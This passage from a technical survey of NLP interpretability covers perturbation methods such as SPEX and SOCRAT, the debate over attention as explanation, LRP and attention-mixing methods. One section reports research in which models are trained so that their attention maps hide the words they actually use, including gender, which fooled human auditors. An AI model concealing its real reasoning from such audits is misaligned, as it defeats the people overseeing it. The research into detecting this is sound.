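The equal-weight line keeps the first three terms and drops the last, so it was off by 1.5 everywhere. SPEX finds the large terms without trying every group by choosing its masks according to an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Here the large terms are the message, and a decoder recovers them from the model's outputs.

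Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a DistilBERT classifier using 160 film reviews. They measured how well each explanation predicted the positive logit on 10,000 random maskings per review. The table gives $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The column for pairs shows Faith-Banzhaf, an older method that fits each individual word and every pair of words.

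| Words in review | SPEX | All pairs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | too slow | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | too slow | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | too slow | 0.59 | −17.31 |

For this classifier, single-word scores capture well over half of the variation, and in short reviews pairs account for most of the rest. The line fits the toy classifier much less well, with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. SHAP gets negative values, but Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the output for other texts. Random masking also removes about half the words, so the measure favours methods fitted to such texts and is less informative about texts close to the original review. In a different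 test, finding the most influential words in short reviews, SPEX did about as well as the methods that fit all pairs.

The method takes many runs of the model, 21,504 for a text of 12 to 36 words and 35,328 for one of 216 to 466 words. For a sentence of 14 words or fewer, running the model on every subset of the words takes fewer runs, at most 16,384.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by using a pattern in the interactions. When a group of words has a large interaction term, the smaller groups within it usually do too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, over 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member of an important group were themselves important. Decision trees learn such patterns easily because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random maskings, trains a set of small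 trees to predict its outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the fit of the full set.

On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, again with DistilBERT, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to fit equally well. It was only about three times faster overall with this small, fast model. Butler and colleagues also found in simulations that the trees do badly when large groups matter but their subsets don't.

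A list of 200 interactions is harder to read than a coloured sentence, as both teams acknowledge. *SPEX* does report agreement with human annotations, but for question answering, where people had marked the sentences needed for an answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations do not group the sentences, whereas SPEX returns combinations. The agreement therefore shows that SPEX found relevant material, but is weaker evidence that it grouped the material correctly.

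### What counts as a missing word

All these calculations depend on how a word is removed. A program can delete the word, which shortens the text and moves the later words forward. It can also replace the word with a mask token, or with the token for unknown words, as Kang and colleagues did. Both deletion and replacement can produce texts unlike anything in the model's training data, which is also a problem when researchers remove words to test the scores.

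A third option is to resample, replacing the word with other words and averaging the outputs. The replacements can come from the whole dataset or only from words that fit the rest of the sentence. Sarpong and Commey note that these two approaches agree only when the features are independent, and the words of a sentence depend on each other.

Suppose "not" is followed by "bad" half the time, with a logit of +2, and by "good" the other half, with a logit of −3. The average logit over these two next words is −0.5, so the leave-one-out score for "bad" is 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5, compared with 3 for plain deletion.

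Resampling words in context keeps the texts realistic, but it can credit words that the model never uses, so it is a poor choice for finding out which words the model uses. For example, the classifier from the first section relies only on a rating such as "9 out of 10". If reviews that contain "superb" usually end with a high rating, knowing that "superb" is present raises the expected output. The word therefore gets a positive score, even though changing it would not change the classifier's output.

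### Translation

Removing a source word can change a translation's length and word order as well as its wording, so there is no single logit to compare before and after. One solution, which Kang and colleagues use for generated text, is to keep the original output fixed and measure how probable it remains when parts of the input are missing. This requires access to the model's probabilities.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, use only the translated text. Their method, SOCRAT, makes plausible variants of the source sentence, translates them all, and looks for source words whose presence correlates with particular words in the translation.

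The variants come from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained here on 10 million English sentences. The first network turns a sentence into a region of a 400-dimensional space, and the second turns any point in that space back into a sentence. Points near the centre of the region give sentences close to the original, and sampling more widely gives more varied ones. The autoencoder turned "Students said they looked forward to his class" into "Some students said they really went to his class" and, at the widest setting, "What having they: visit to his language?" The variants are not always plausible, so the sampling width is a compromise between variety and plausibility.

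After translating the variants, SOCRAT fits a separate logistic regression for each token $y_j$ of the original translation:

$$P(y_j \text{ appears in the new translation}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \theta_{ij} z_i\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the original source token $i$ is still in the variant, and $\theta_{ij}$ measures how strongly that token's presence predicts $y_j$. The regression is Bayesian, so it also gives an uncertainty for each $\theta_{ij}$, which is large if the token rarely changed across the variants. Like LIME, it assumes the source words contribute separately. It also records only which original words remain, so the effect of a new word can look like the effect of the word it replaced.

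The estimates form a graph with source tokens on one side, target tokens on the other, and a weighted link between each pair. SOCRAT then divides the graph into chunks, each containing tokens from both languages, to minimise the total weight of the links between chunks. To allow for uncertainty, it minimises this total for a bad case in which a set number of links are stronger than estimated. The chunks with the weakest links to the rest come first in the explanation, since they are the most self-contained.

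Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tried SOCRAT on a pronunciation dictionary, where the right links between letters and sounds are largely known. They marked these links by hand for 100 words and used dictionary words with similar spellings as the variants. SOCRAT's alignment error rate, which measures disagreement between predicted and hand-marked links, came within about ten percentage points of that of a dedicated alignment program trained on the whole dictionary.

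An English-to-German experiment compared explanations of translations by Microsoft's Azure service, a neural system and a human translator, using 100 variants of each sentence. The three translations of "Students said they looked forward to his class" differed, but the chunks of linked words mostly matched the same two phrases. The links were stronger for the human, perhaps because the human saw the variants together and translated them consistently. If so, the strength of the links partly reflects consistency between translations, which limits what it can show about a single translation.

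A planted error provides the clearest evidence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs with informal French, such as the pronoun *tu*, and put "However" at the start of the English side. They trained a translation model on these and a million pairs without the word. For "However, you might think this is good", the model produced a French sentence starting with *Tu peux*. Using 50 variants of the sentence, SOCRAT linked "However" strongly to both *Tu* and *peux*. Removing "However" switched the translation to the formal register, which confirmed the link. Leave-one-out would have found the same error with seven extra translations, one for each word.

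They then looked for gender bias in Azure's translations into French. In a sentence about a charming dancer, "charming" had a strong link to *danseuse*, the feminine noun, and in one about a talented doctor, "doctor" had a strong link to *ce*, the masculine "this". They think grammar explains neither link. That seems right for "charming", but *ce* has to agree with *médecin*, the French noun for "doctor", so the second link has a grammatical explanation. A plural sentence that required no choice of gender had much weaker links between distant words, which is consistent with gender bias in the "charming" example but doesn't prove it. Replacing only "charming" and translating the sentence again would test this directly.

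## Do attention weights explain a prediction, and can credit be traced through the layers?

Removing words means running the model again, often many times. Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them on the way to its prediction. An attention layer gives each token a weight $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, with all the weights summing to 1, and uses them to mix the tokens' representations $h_t$ into one vector:

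$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

In a simple sentiment classifier, this vector goes straight to the final layer, which computes the label. A weight of 0.6 on "waste" therefore looks as if 60% of the prediction came from that word. A translation model computes a new set of weights over the source for every output token, so its attention weights already have the shape of an attribution matrix. Ferrando (2021), in *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, an overview of the field, grants that reading the weights this way seems logical.

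But a weight applies to a representation $h_t$, and the encoder, an earlier part of the network, has usually mixed information from other words into it. Let $v_t$ be the logit that $h_t$ would produce alone. If the final layer is linear, the logit for the whole text is $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. Suppose an LSTM has spread the negative sentiment of "what a waste" across the representations of all three words, so that their values are −4.2, −4.0 and −4.1. Any set of weights then gives a logit between −4.2 and −4.0, so the weights barely affect the prediction.

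### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention in bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs) with one attention layer. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

The first test used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average $\tau$ for each review dataset, or a range if the averages for the positive and negative classes differ.

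| Comparison | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | 0.38–0.40 | 0.37 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | 0.33–0.34 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Attention and gradients, no mixing of words | 0.69 | 0.65–0.66 |

The last row uses a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so each weight belongs to one word, and the agreement is much better. Jain and Wallace concede that the many unimportant words in a text may add noise to $\tau$. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the BiLSTM's weaker agreement, since gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with its attention.

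The second test changed only the attention weights of a trained model. One version shuffled the weights at random. The other searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. For an IMDB review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave an output of 0.01, which is very negative. The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many of the texts, very different weights gave nearly the same output. Exceptions included medical records in which a few words indicate diabetes, where changing the weights did change positive predictions.

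This shows that the output does not depend on attention to "waste" in particular. "Was" may still be a worse explanation, because the model never produced the second set of weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the part of the network that computes attention might be very unlikely to produce them.

### Erasing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the representations, without considering the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Three of their four datasets contained reviews with five or ten possible ratings, and the fourth contained questions sorted by topic.

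Erasing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But in networks that attend to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, erasing the highest weight left the label unchanged in over 80% of texts on every dataset. This may be partly because several sentences of a review express the same verdict. Leave-one-out has the same problem with duplicated words.

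Serrano and Smith therefore kept erasing attention weights, in several different orders, until the label changed. One order went from the highest weight to the lowest, and another ranked the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to each. In every model with an encoder that mixes information across words, the texts where the gradient order changed the label sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

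The gradient has an advantage here because, unlike the weight alone, it reflects how the representation behind the weight would affect the output. Even so, erasing in either order often had to continue through a large share of the text before the label changed. Models that mixed only neighbouring words changed their labels much sooner than models with recurrent encoders, which suggests that the recurrent encoders had spread the evidence widely. Serrano and Smith did not test translation, where a changed decision would mean little because almost any change might alter the output.

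### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each review. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the model combines their values into a single number, so unsurprisingly many combinations give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one explanation even if others exist.

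They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. When they fixed every attention weight at the same value, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. Because the weights hardly affect accuracy on SST, they consider it a borderline case for testing whether attention explains predictions.

In a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to match the first model's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On SST, the average distance between the two models' attention was 0.514, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the second model's F1 score was 0.823. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such models exist but that the earlier per-review search greatly exaggerated how freely attention can vary. For sentiment, their results support Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title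 suggests. One IMDB model had a distance of 0.615 and still scored 0.905, slightly above the original.

The best evidence for attention comes from another experiment, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed weights from different sources on a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too.

| Source of the weights | F1 on SST | F1 on IMDB |
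|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, although on SST the gain over equal weights was small. The alternative weights seriously hurt performance. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that tend to mark useful words, unlike random or arbitrary weights. However, a word that is useful to the simple network may not be the one the LSTM relied on for a given review, so the experiment does not show faithfulness.

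Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that researchers who want the one true, faithful account of a prediction should be cautious about attention. They defend it mainly as a source of plausible explanations and a partial view of how the model works, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. It is unclear how far the result about alternative models extends beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training method on question answering and on inference between sentences, where it failed to produce different weights.

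### Models that hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that a developer can deliberately make attention misleading. They penalized the model during training for attending to chosen words, so the finished model itself produces the misleading weights.

For sentiment, they appended the neutral opening sentence of a Wikipedia article to each SST review and penalised attention to the review itself. A model that ignores the review can only guess, at about 50% accuracy. BERT originally scored 90.8%, and the highest share of attention any head gave the review was 96.2%. Training with the strongest penalty cut that share to below 0.001%, yet accuracy was still 90.2%. The model must have been using the review, even though a heat map would have shown nearly all the attention on the Wikipedia sentence.

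Smaller models lost more accuracy when a penalty reduced their attention to the review. A BiLSTM's attention to the review fell from 77.7% to 0.04%, and its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. The accuracy of a model with no encoder fell to chance under the strongest penalty.

The translation experiment used English image captions, their German translations and a recurrent encoder-decoder. For each German word, Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to the English words that an alignment program had linked to it.

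| Attention | BLEU | Share of attention on linked words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Mild penalty | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Strong penalty | 20.6 | 1.1% |
| Equal weights | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| No attention | 14.9 | 0% |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The mild penalty lowered the score only slightly. The strong one lowered it noticeably, but the model still did better than one with equal attention weights. So a translation model can also, to some extent, use information from a source word without attending to its position.

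The models did this in several ways. Recurrent encoders passed the information to neighbouring positions before attention was applied. In a task where pronouns determine the label, Pruthi and colleagues zeroed a trained BiLSTM's attention to the pronouns, and it still got over 99% of cases right. A model without an encoder could not pass information between positions, so it enlarged the pronouns' embeddings, and a tiny weight then multiplied a large vector.

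They also showed three graduate students attention maps for a classifier that used gender to tell physicians from surgeons. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw manipulated attention. Three people are a small sample, but people might use attention for exactly this kind of audit. The heat map alone can't rule out that training has hidden something, though this result doesn't show that ordinary training does so.

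### From one layer to many heads

Apart from BERT, these models had attention only near the output. A Transformer has attention in every layer, and each layer has several heads that compute separate weights. The usual BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one sentence yields 144 attention matrices, and it is unclear which to show.

Averaging attention weights can hide important differences. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model instructed not to use a certain word. Average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it complied, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper treats attention as a signal of where information is routed, not of whether the model uses that information.

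Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a better use for the individual heads. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of the input $i$ by a weighted sum of the attention that it receives:

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh} A_{lh}(i)$$

Here $A_{lh}(i)$ is the attention from head $h$ of layer $l$. The program learns the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ in a training phase, by removing random parts of many inputs and fitting the coefficients to the effects. It can then explain a new text without removing anything. In one example, a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head concentrated on the three distances in the passage, while two others gave more weight to words that seemed unrelated to the answer.

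Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 matches methods that remove parts of every new input, and is several times more efficient. They tested it on passages given to a language model and on the model's intermediate reasoning, so the tests do not show how well it would work for a review or a translation. The result still suggests that attention contains useful evidence once someone has checked which heads to trust.

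Another correction accounts for the size of the vectors. In a Transformer, an attention head multiplies each attention weight by the token's value vector, which holds the information the token passes on. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to measure the length of this product instead of the weight alone, as Ferrando describes. By this measure, a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes more (0.8) than a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1 (0.5). The measure would expose the enlarged embeddings in Pruthi and colleagues' simplest model, but not information that had already moved to another position.

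### Passing credit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) deals with that movement by following the prediction back through the network. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for image classifiers. It starts with the output, usually a logit, and divides it among the neurons that produced it. Each of those neurons then divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons below, until the shares reach the input. The total stays the same in every layer:

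$$f(x) = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

In this conservation equation, $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. The last sum runs over all the embedding values in the input, and adding the relevances of one token's values gives that token's score. The token scores therefore add up to the output itself, rather than to its difference from a baseline as in completeness.

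The equation doesn't say how a neuron should divide its relevance, and LRP has several rules for this. Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, which is the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection, and let $z_j$ be the sum that $j$ receives. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

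The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by a value close to zero. Both $\epsilon$ and the network's bias terms (constants added to each neuron's sum) absorb a little relevance, so relevance is only approximately conserved. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) sets $\epsilon$ to 0.001.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

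$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $z^+$ keeps the positive contributions and replaces the others with 0, and $z^-$ does the same for the negative ones. Suppose three inputs contribute 4, −2 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 3:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
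|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with negligible $\epsilon$ | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4.8 | −3 | 1.2 | 3 |

All three rules conserve relevance, but the second discards negative evidence. If every layer uses the second rule and the logit is positive, no word can have a negative score. This produces tidy heat maps, but the rule is a poor choice for a review with opposing evidence, such as "dull" and "superb".

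### Gates and products

A product of two neurons needs a separate rule. In the toy classifier, the logit for "not bad" is the sum of −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +6 for their product. The epsilon rule passes these three amounts back, but it doesn't determine how much of the 6 each word receives.

| Treatment of the product | "not" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the 6 to "not" | 5 | −3 | 2 |
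| All of the 6 to "bad" | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Half to each | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The first two rows come from adding the words in one order or the other, and the third matches the Shapley values. Gradient times input counts the 6 twice, which breaks conservation.

Throughout an LSTM, gates with values between 0 and 1 multiply signals to control how much of them passes. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave all the relevance at each of these products to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect, because it helps determine how much relevance reaches the product.

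They applied the rule to a bidirectional LSTM that sorts SST sentences into five classes, and compared the results with those from squared gradients. For the target "very negative", squared gradients gave fairly high scores to words of praise such as "thrilling", while LRP scored such words negatively and words like "horrible" positively. The model misclassified the very positive sentence "it never fails to engage us". The word "fails" had a strongly negative score for the correct class, which makes it a likely cause of the error.

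LRP's scores for negation also depended on context. With "very negative" as the target, "n't" scored below zero in "do n't waste your money" but above zero before "good" or "funny", as a reader would expect of a word that reverses others. But squared gradients are never negative, so the comparison was bound to favour LRP on this point. Gradient times input would have been a fairer baseline. The heat maps also show that the scores are plausible more than that they are faithful to the model. The model got only 46.3% of the five-class labels right, so sensible-looking scores don't necessarily mean that its decisions were sensible.

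Ding and colleagues used LRP in 2017 to trace the hidden states of a recurrent encoder-decoder translation model with attention back to source and target words. They divided the relevance of a product between its two factors in proportion to their values, so a gate could receive credit too. This can go wrong when the factors have opposite signs. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of −0.4 and the product has a relevance of 1, the gate receives 5 and the signal receives −4.

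In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out that Ding and colleagues had validated their method only by looking at examples. Arras and colleagues compared the product rules on a task with a known answer. An LSTM read a sequence of pairs, each made up of a number and a zero. In two of the pairs the number came first, and the LSTM learned to add these two numbers. The scores for these two numbers should therefore match their values, and all other scores should be zero. The rule that gives all the credit to the signal did this almost perfectly, as did gradient times input and setting each input to zero in turn. The proportional rule and an equal split between gate and signal were not among the successful methods. The LSTM had only one hidden unit, so the test checks for basic errors but doesn't guarantee that a method works on real text.

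### Relevance in Transformers

The same choice arises again in Transformers, where each head multiplies attention weights by value vectors. An early adaptation of LRP, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), ranked the heads of a translation model but did not trace credit back to the input words. Voita and colleagues later extended LRP to the input words to compare how much the source and the target prefix each contribute to a prediction.

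In 2022 Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. All the credit then goes to the value vectors, much as the LSTM rule gives it to the signal, and none goes to the words that caused the model to attend where it did. They also treated the scaling factor in layer normalisation, which keeps vectors at a standard size, as a constant. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and not in the feed-forward blocks, which transform each token separately.

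AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also passes relevance through the attention weights. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the weight and the value vector, so that words can earn credit for directing attention. The method is efficient because it needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies it to forecasting models, writes the scores as

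$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching numbers and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient with altered rules for certain layers. In the toy classifier, halving the gradient of the product changes the gradient for "not" from 5 to −1 + 3 = 2, and the gradient for "bad" from 3 to −3 + 3 = 0. LRP is therefore closer to gradient times input than its description suggests, and the altered rules are what restore conservation.

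Researchers are still revising those rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that Transformer explanations have credited the identities of words but not their positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which doesn't need a new implementation for each kind of model. It works on the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients. Each operation passes relevance on once it has received all the relevance due from the operations above it.

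LRP scores can differ from the effect of deleting a word, a problem that *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines. One reason, seen in the toy classifier, is that leave-one-out counts the interaction twice, which conservation does not allow. Some divergence therefore follows from the definitions and doesn't prove that either set of scores is wrong.

### Following the mixture forwards

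A simpler family of methods estimates how much of each word reaches each position in the last layer. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, does this by multiplying attention matrices. It first averages the heads in each layer. It then allows for the residual connection, a bypass that adds each token's old representation to the output of the attention block, by averaging the attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix $I$:

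$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{2} A + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Take a model with two layers and the input "not bad". Each row belongs to a position in the layer's output, and the columns show how much it takes from "not" and from "bad". Suppose the adjusted matrices are

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their product gives the shares over both layers:

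$$\hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.28 \\ 0.36 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the position of "bad" takes only 0.1 from the position of "not", but over both layers it gets 0.36 from the word "not". Of this, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 comes through the position of "not", and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 comes through the position of "bad", which had already taken 0.3 from the word "not" in the first layer. Looking only at the last layer would miss most of the influence.

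Rollout gives the residual connection and the attention block equal weight, whatever their actual sizes, and ignores the value vectors, layer normalisation, the feed-forward blocks and the final classifier. The shares it gives to input words are never below zero and are the same whether the class being explained is "positive" or "negative". They can therefore show that information from "not" reached the position of "bad", but they cannot show that it changed the prediction.

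ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in 2022, replaces the attention weights with a measure of what each token contributes. The output $y_i$ of an attention block at position $i$ is a sum of vectors $T_{ij}$, one from each token $j$, apart from bias terms. These vectors include the value vectors, the residual connection and layer normalisation. The closer $T_{ij}$ is to the total, the larger its share:

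$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0, \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1)}$$

$\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If two tokens contribute (4, 1) and (−1, 2), the total is (3, 3), with a norm of 6. The two vectors are at distances of 3 and 5 from the total. Subtracting these distances from 6 leaves 3 and 1, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Shares based on the vectors' own norms, 5 and 3, would be 0.63 and 0.37. ALTI gives the second token a smaller share because part of its contribution points away from the total.

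ALTI then multiplies the matrices of shares across layers, as rollout does. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks, and because it replaces negative differences with 0, it hides tokens that work against the rest. The basic version covers a single stack of layers, such as BERT, and an extension, ALTI+, handles encoder-decoder translation models.

Value zeroing, from a 2023 paper by Mohebbi and colleagues, measures the mixing by experiment. Within one layer, the program replaces a token's value vector with zeros, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at every position. The score for the effect of token $j$ on position $i$ is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs:

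$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j})$$

If the output at a position changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), the distance is about 0.29, but if it changes to (2, 2), the distance is 0, because cosine distance depends only on direction. After scaling each row to sum to 1, the program can again multiply the matrices across layers.

Value zeroing recomputes the whole layer, so it includes the feed-forward block that rollout and ALTI leave out. It requires one recalculation per token in every layer. A vector of zeros may also be unlike any vector the layer received in training, a problem similar to the one caused by removing a word from the input. Multiplying the matrices still assumes that the effects of separate layers combine in simple proportions, although a later feed-forward block may amplify a small change or cancel a large one.

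## How much of a translated word comes from the source sentence?

A translation model predicts each token from two inputs, the source sentence and the target prefix. If the prefix dominates, the model can produce a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source. Methods that trace credit through the layers can estimate how much each input contributed by adding up the scores of its tokens.

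Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Let $R_t(x_i)$ be the relevance of source token $i$ for output token $t$, and $R_t(y_j)$ the relevance of prefix token $j$, scaled so that everything sums to 1. The two shares are then

$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_i R_t(x_i), \qquad R_t(\text{prefix}) = \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j), \qquad R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

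The first output token has no prefix, so its source share is 1. For later tokens, relevance starts at the logit of the highest-scoring token. In each decoder layer, some of the relevance passes through cross-attention to the encoder, and the rest continues down the decoder towards the prefix. The relevance that reaches the encoder then passes down to the source tokens.

Voita and colleagues argue that conservation makes LRP uniquely suited to measuring the source's share of a prediction. Integrated gradients also divides a fixed total, but its scores can be negative. For example, a source score of +3 and a prefix score of −2 sum to 1, which would give the source a meaningless share of 300%. Voita and colleagues avoid this by using the version of the alpha-beta rule that discards negative contributions. They chose it for plausibility, because heat maps with negative contributions did not look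 reasonable.

### What shifts the balance

Voita and colleagues trained Transformers on 1 million to 30 million English–French sentence pairs. They averaged each result over 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source and target lengths, such as 20 and 23 tokens. In the model trained on 1 million pairs, the source sentence's share of each prediction fell as the translation proceeded, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence token. The researchers suggest that as the translated prefix grows, it becomes clearer which source words to use, but keeping the translation fluent takes more control.

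Some of the fall probably occurs because the source tokens share credit with more output tokens as the translation grows. If every token received equal credit, the source share would be 20/21, or 95%, at the second output token and 20/42, or 48%, at the last. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that the model changes how it works partway through a sentence.

Comparisons at the same position avoid this problem. Models trained on more data generally had a higher source share, with credit concentrated on fewer source tokens. The source share was also higher when the prefix came from the model's own translation than when it came from a human reference, perhaps because the model's translations are simpler. When Voita and colleagues supplied the start of an unrelated French sentence as the prefix, the source share dropped at every position, even after a single unrelated token. They connect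 this drop with hallucinated translations.

Changing how the model was trained also changed the source share. A model normally trains on correct prefixes but translates from its own, which may contain mistakes. This mismatch is known as exposure bias, and minimum risk training avoids it by scoring whole translations that the model produces. Of the models compared, the one trained this way kept the highest source share when given unrelated prefixes. Replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during training also raised the source share, while doing the same to source tokens lowered it. Corrupting one input during training should teach a model to rely on it less, so these results support the direction of the changes the method measures, though not the exact size of a share.

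### Splitting each decoder layer

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, introduced ALTI+, which extends ALTI to encoder-decoder models and gives shares for a single translation. Each decoder layer first mixes the prefix positions through self-attention. It then adds information from the encoder through cross-attention, while a residual connection carries the prefix information past the cross-attention. ALTI+ works as follows:

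1. Multiply the ALTI matrices of all the encoder layers, to find how much of each source token reaches each encoder output.
2. In each decoder layer, divide the output of the cross-attention block between the encoder outputs and the residual connection.
3. Divide the residual's share among the prefix positions, using the ALTI contributions of the self-attention block.
4. Use the encoder matrix to convert the shares of the encoder outputs into shares of source tokens.
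5. Combine the decoder layers.

Suppose a model is translating "The teacher" into Dutch and has written *De*, so the prefix is a start marker and *De*. In the first decoder layer, suppose the cross-attention block takes 0.1 from the encoder output for "The", 0.5 from the output for "teacher" and 0.4 from the residual connection. If self-attention took 0.25 from the start marker and 0.75 from *De*, the start marker gets 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and *De* gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

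The encoder has also mixed the two English words. Suppose its output for "The" is 0.9 from "The" and 0.1 from "teacher", and its output for "teacher" is 0.2 from "The" and 0.8 from "teacher". Then "teacher" gets 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.41, and "The" gets 0.19.

| | "The" | "teacher" | Start marker | *De* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share after the first decoder layer | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

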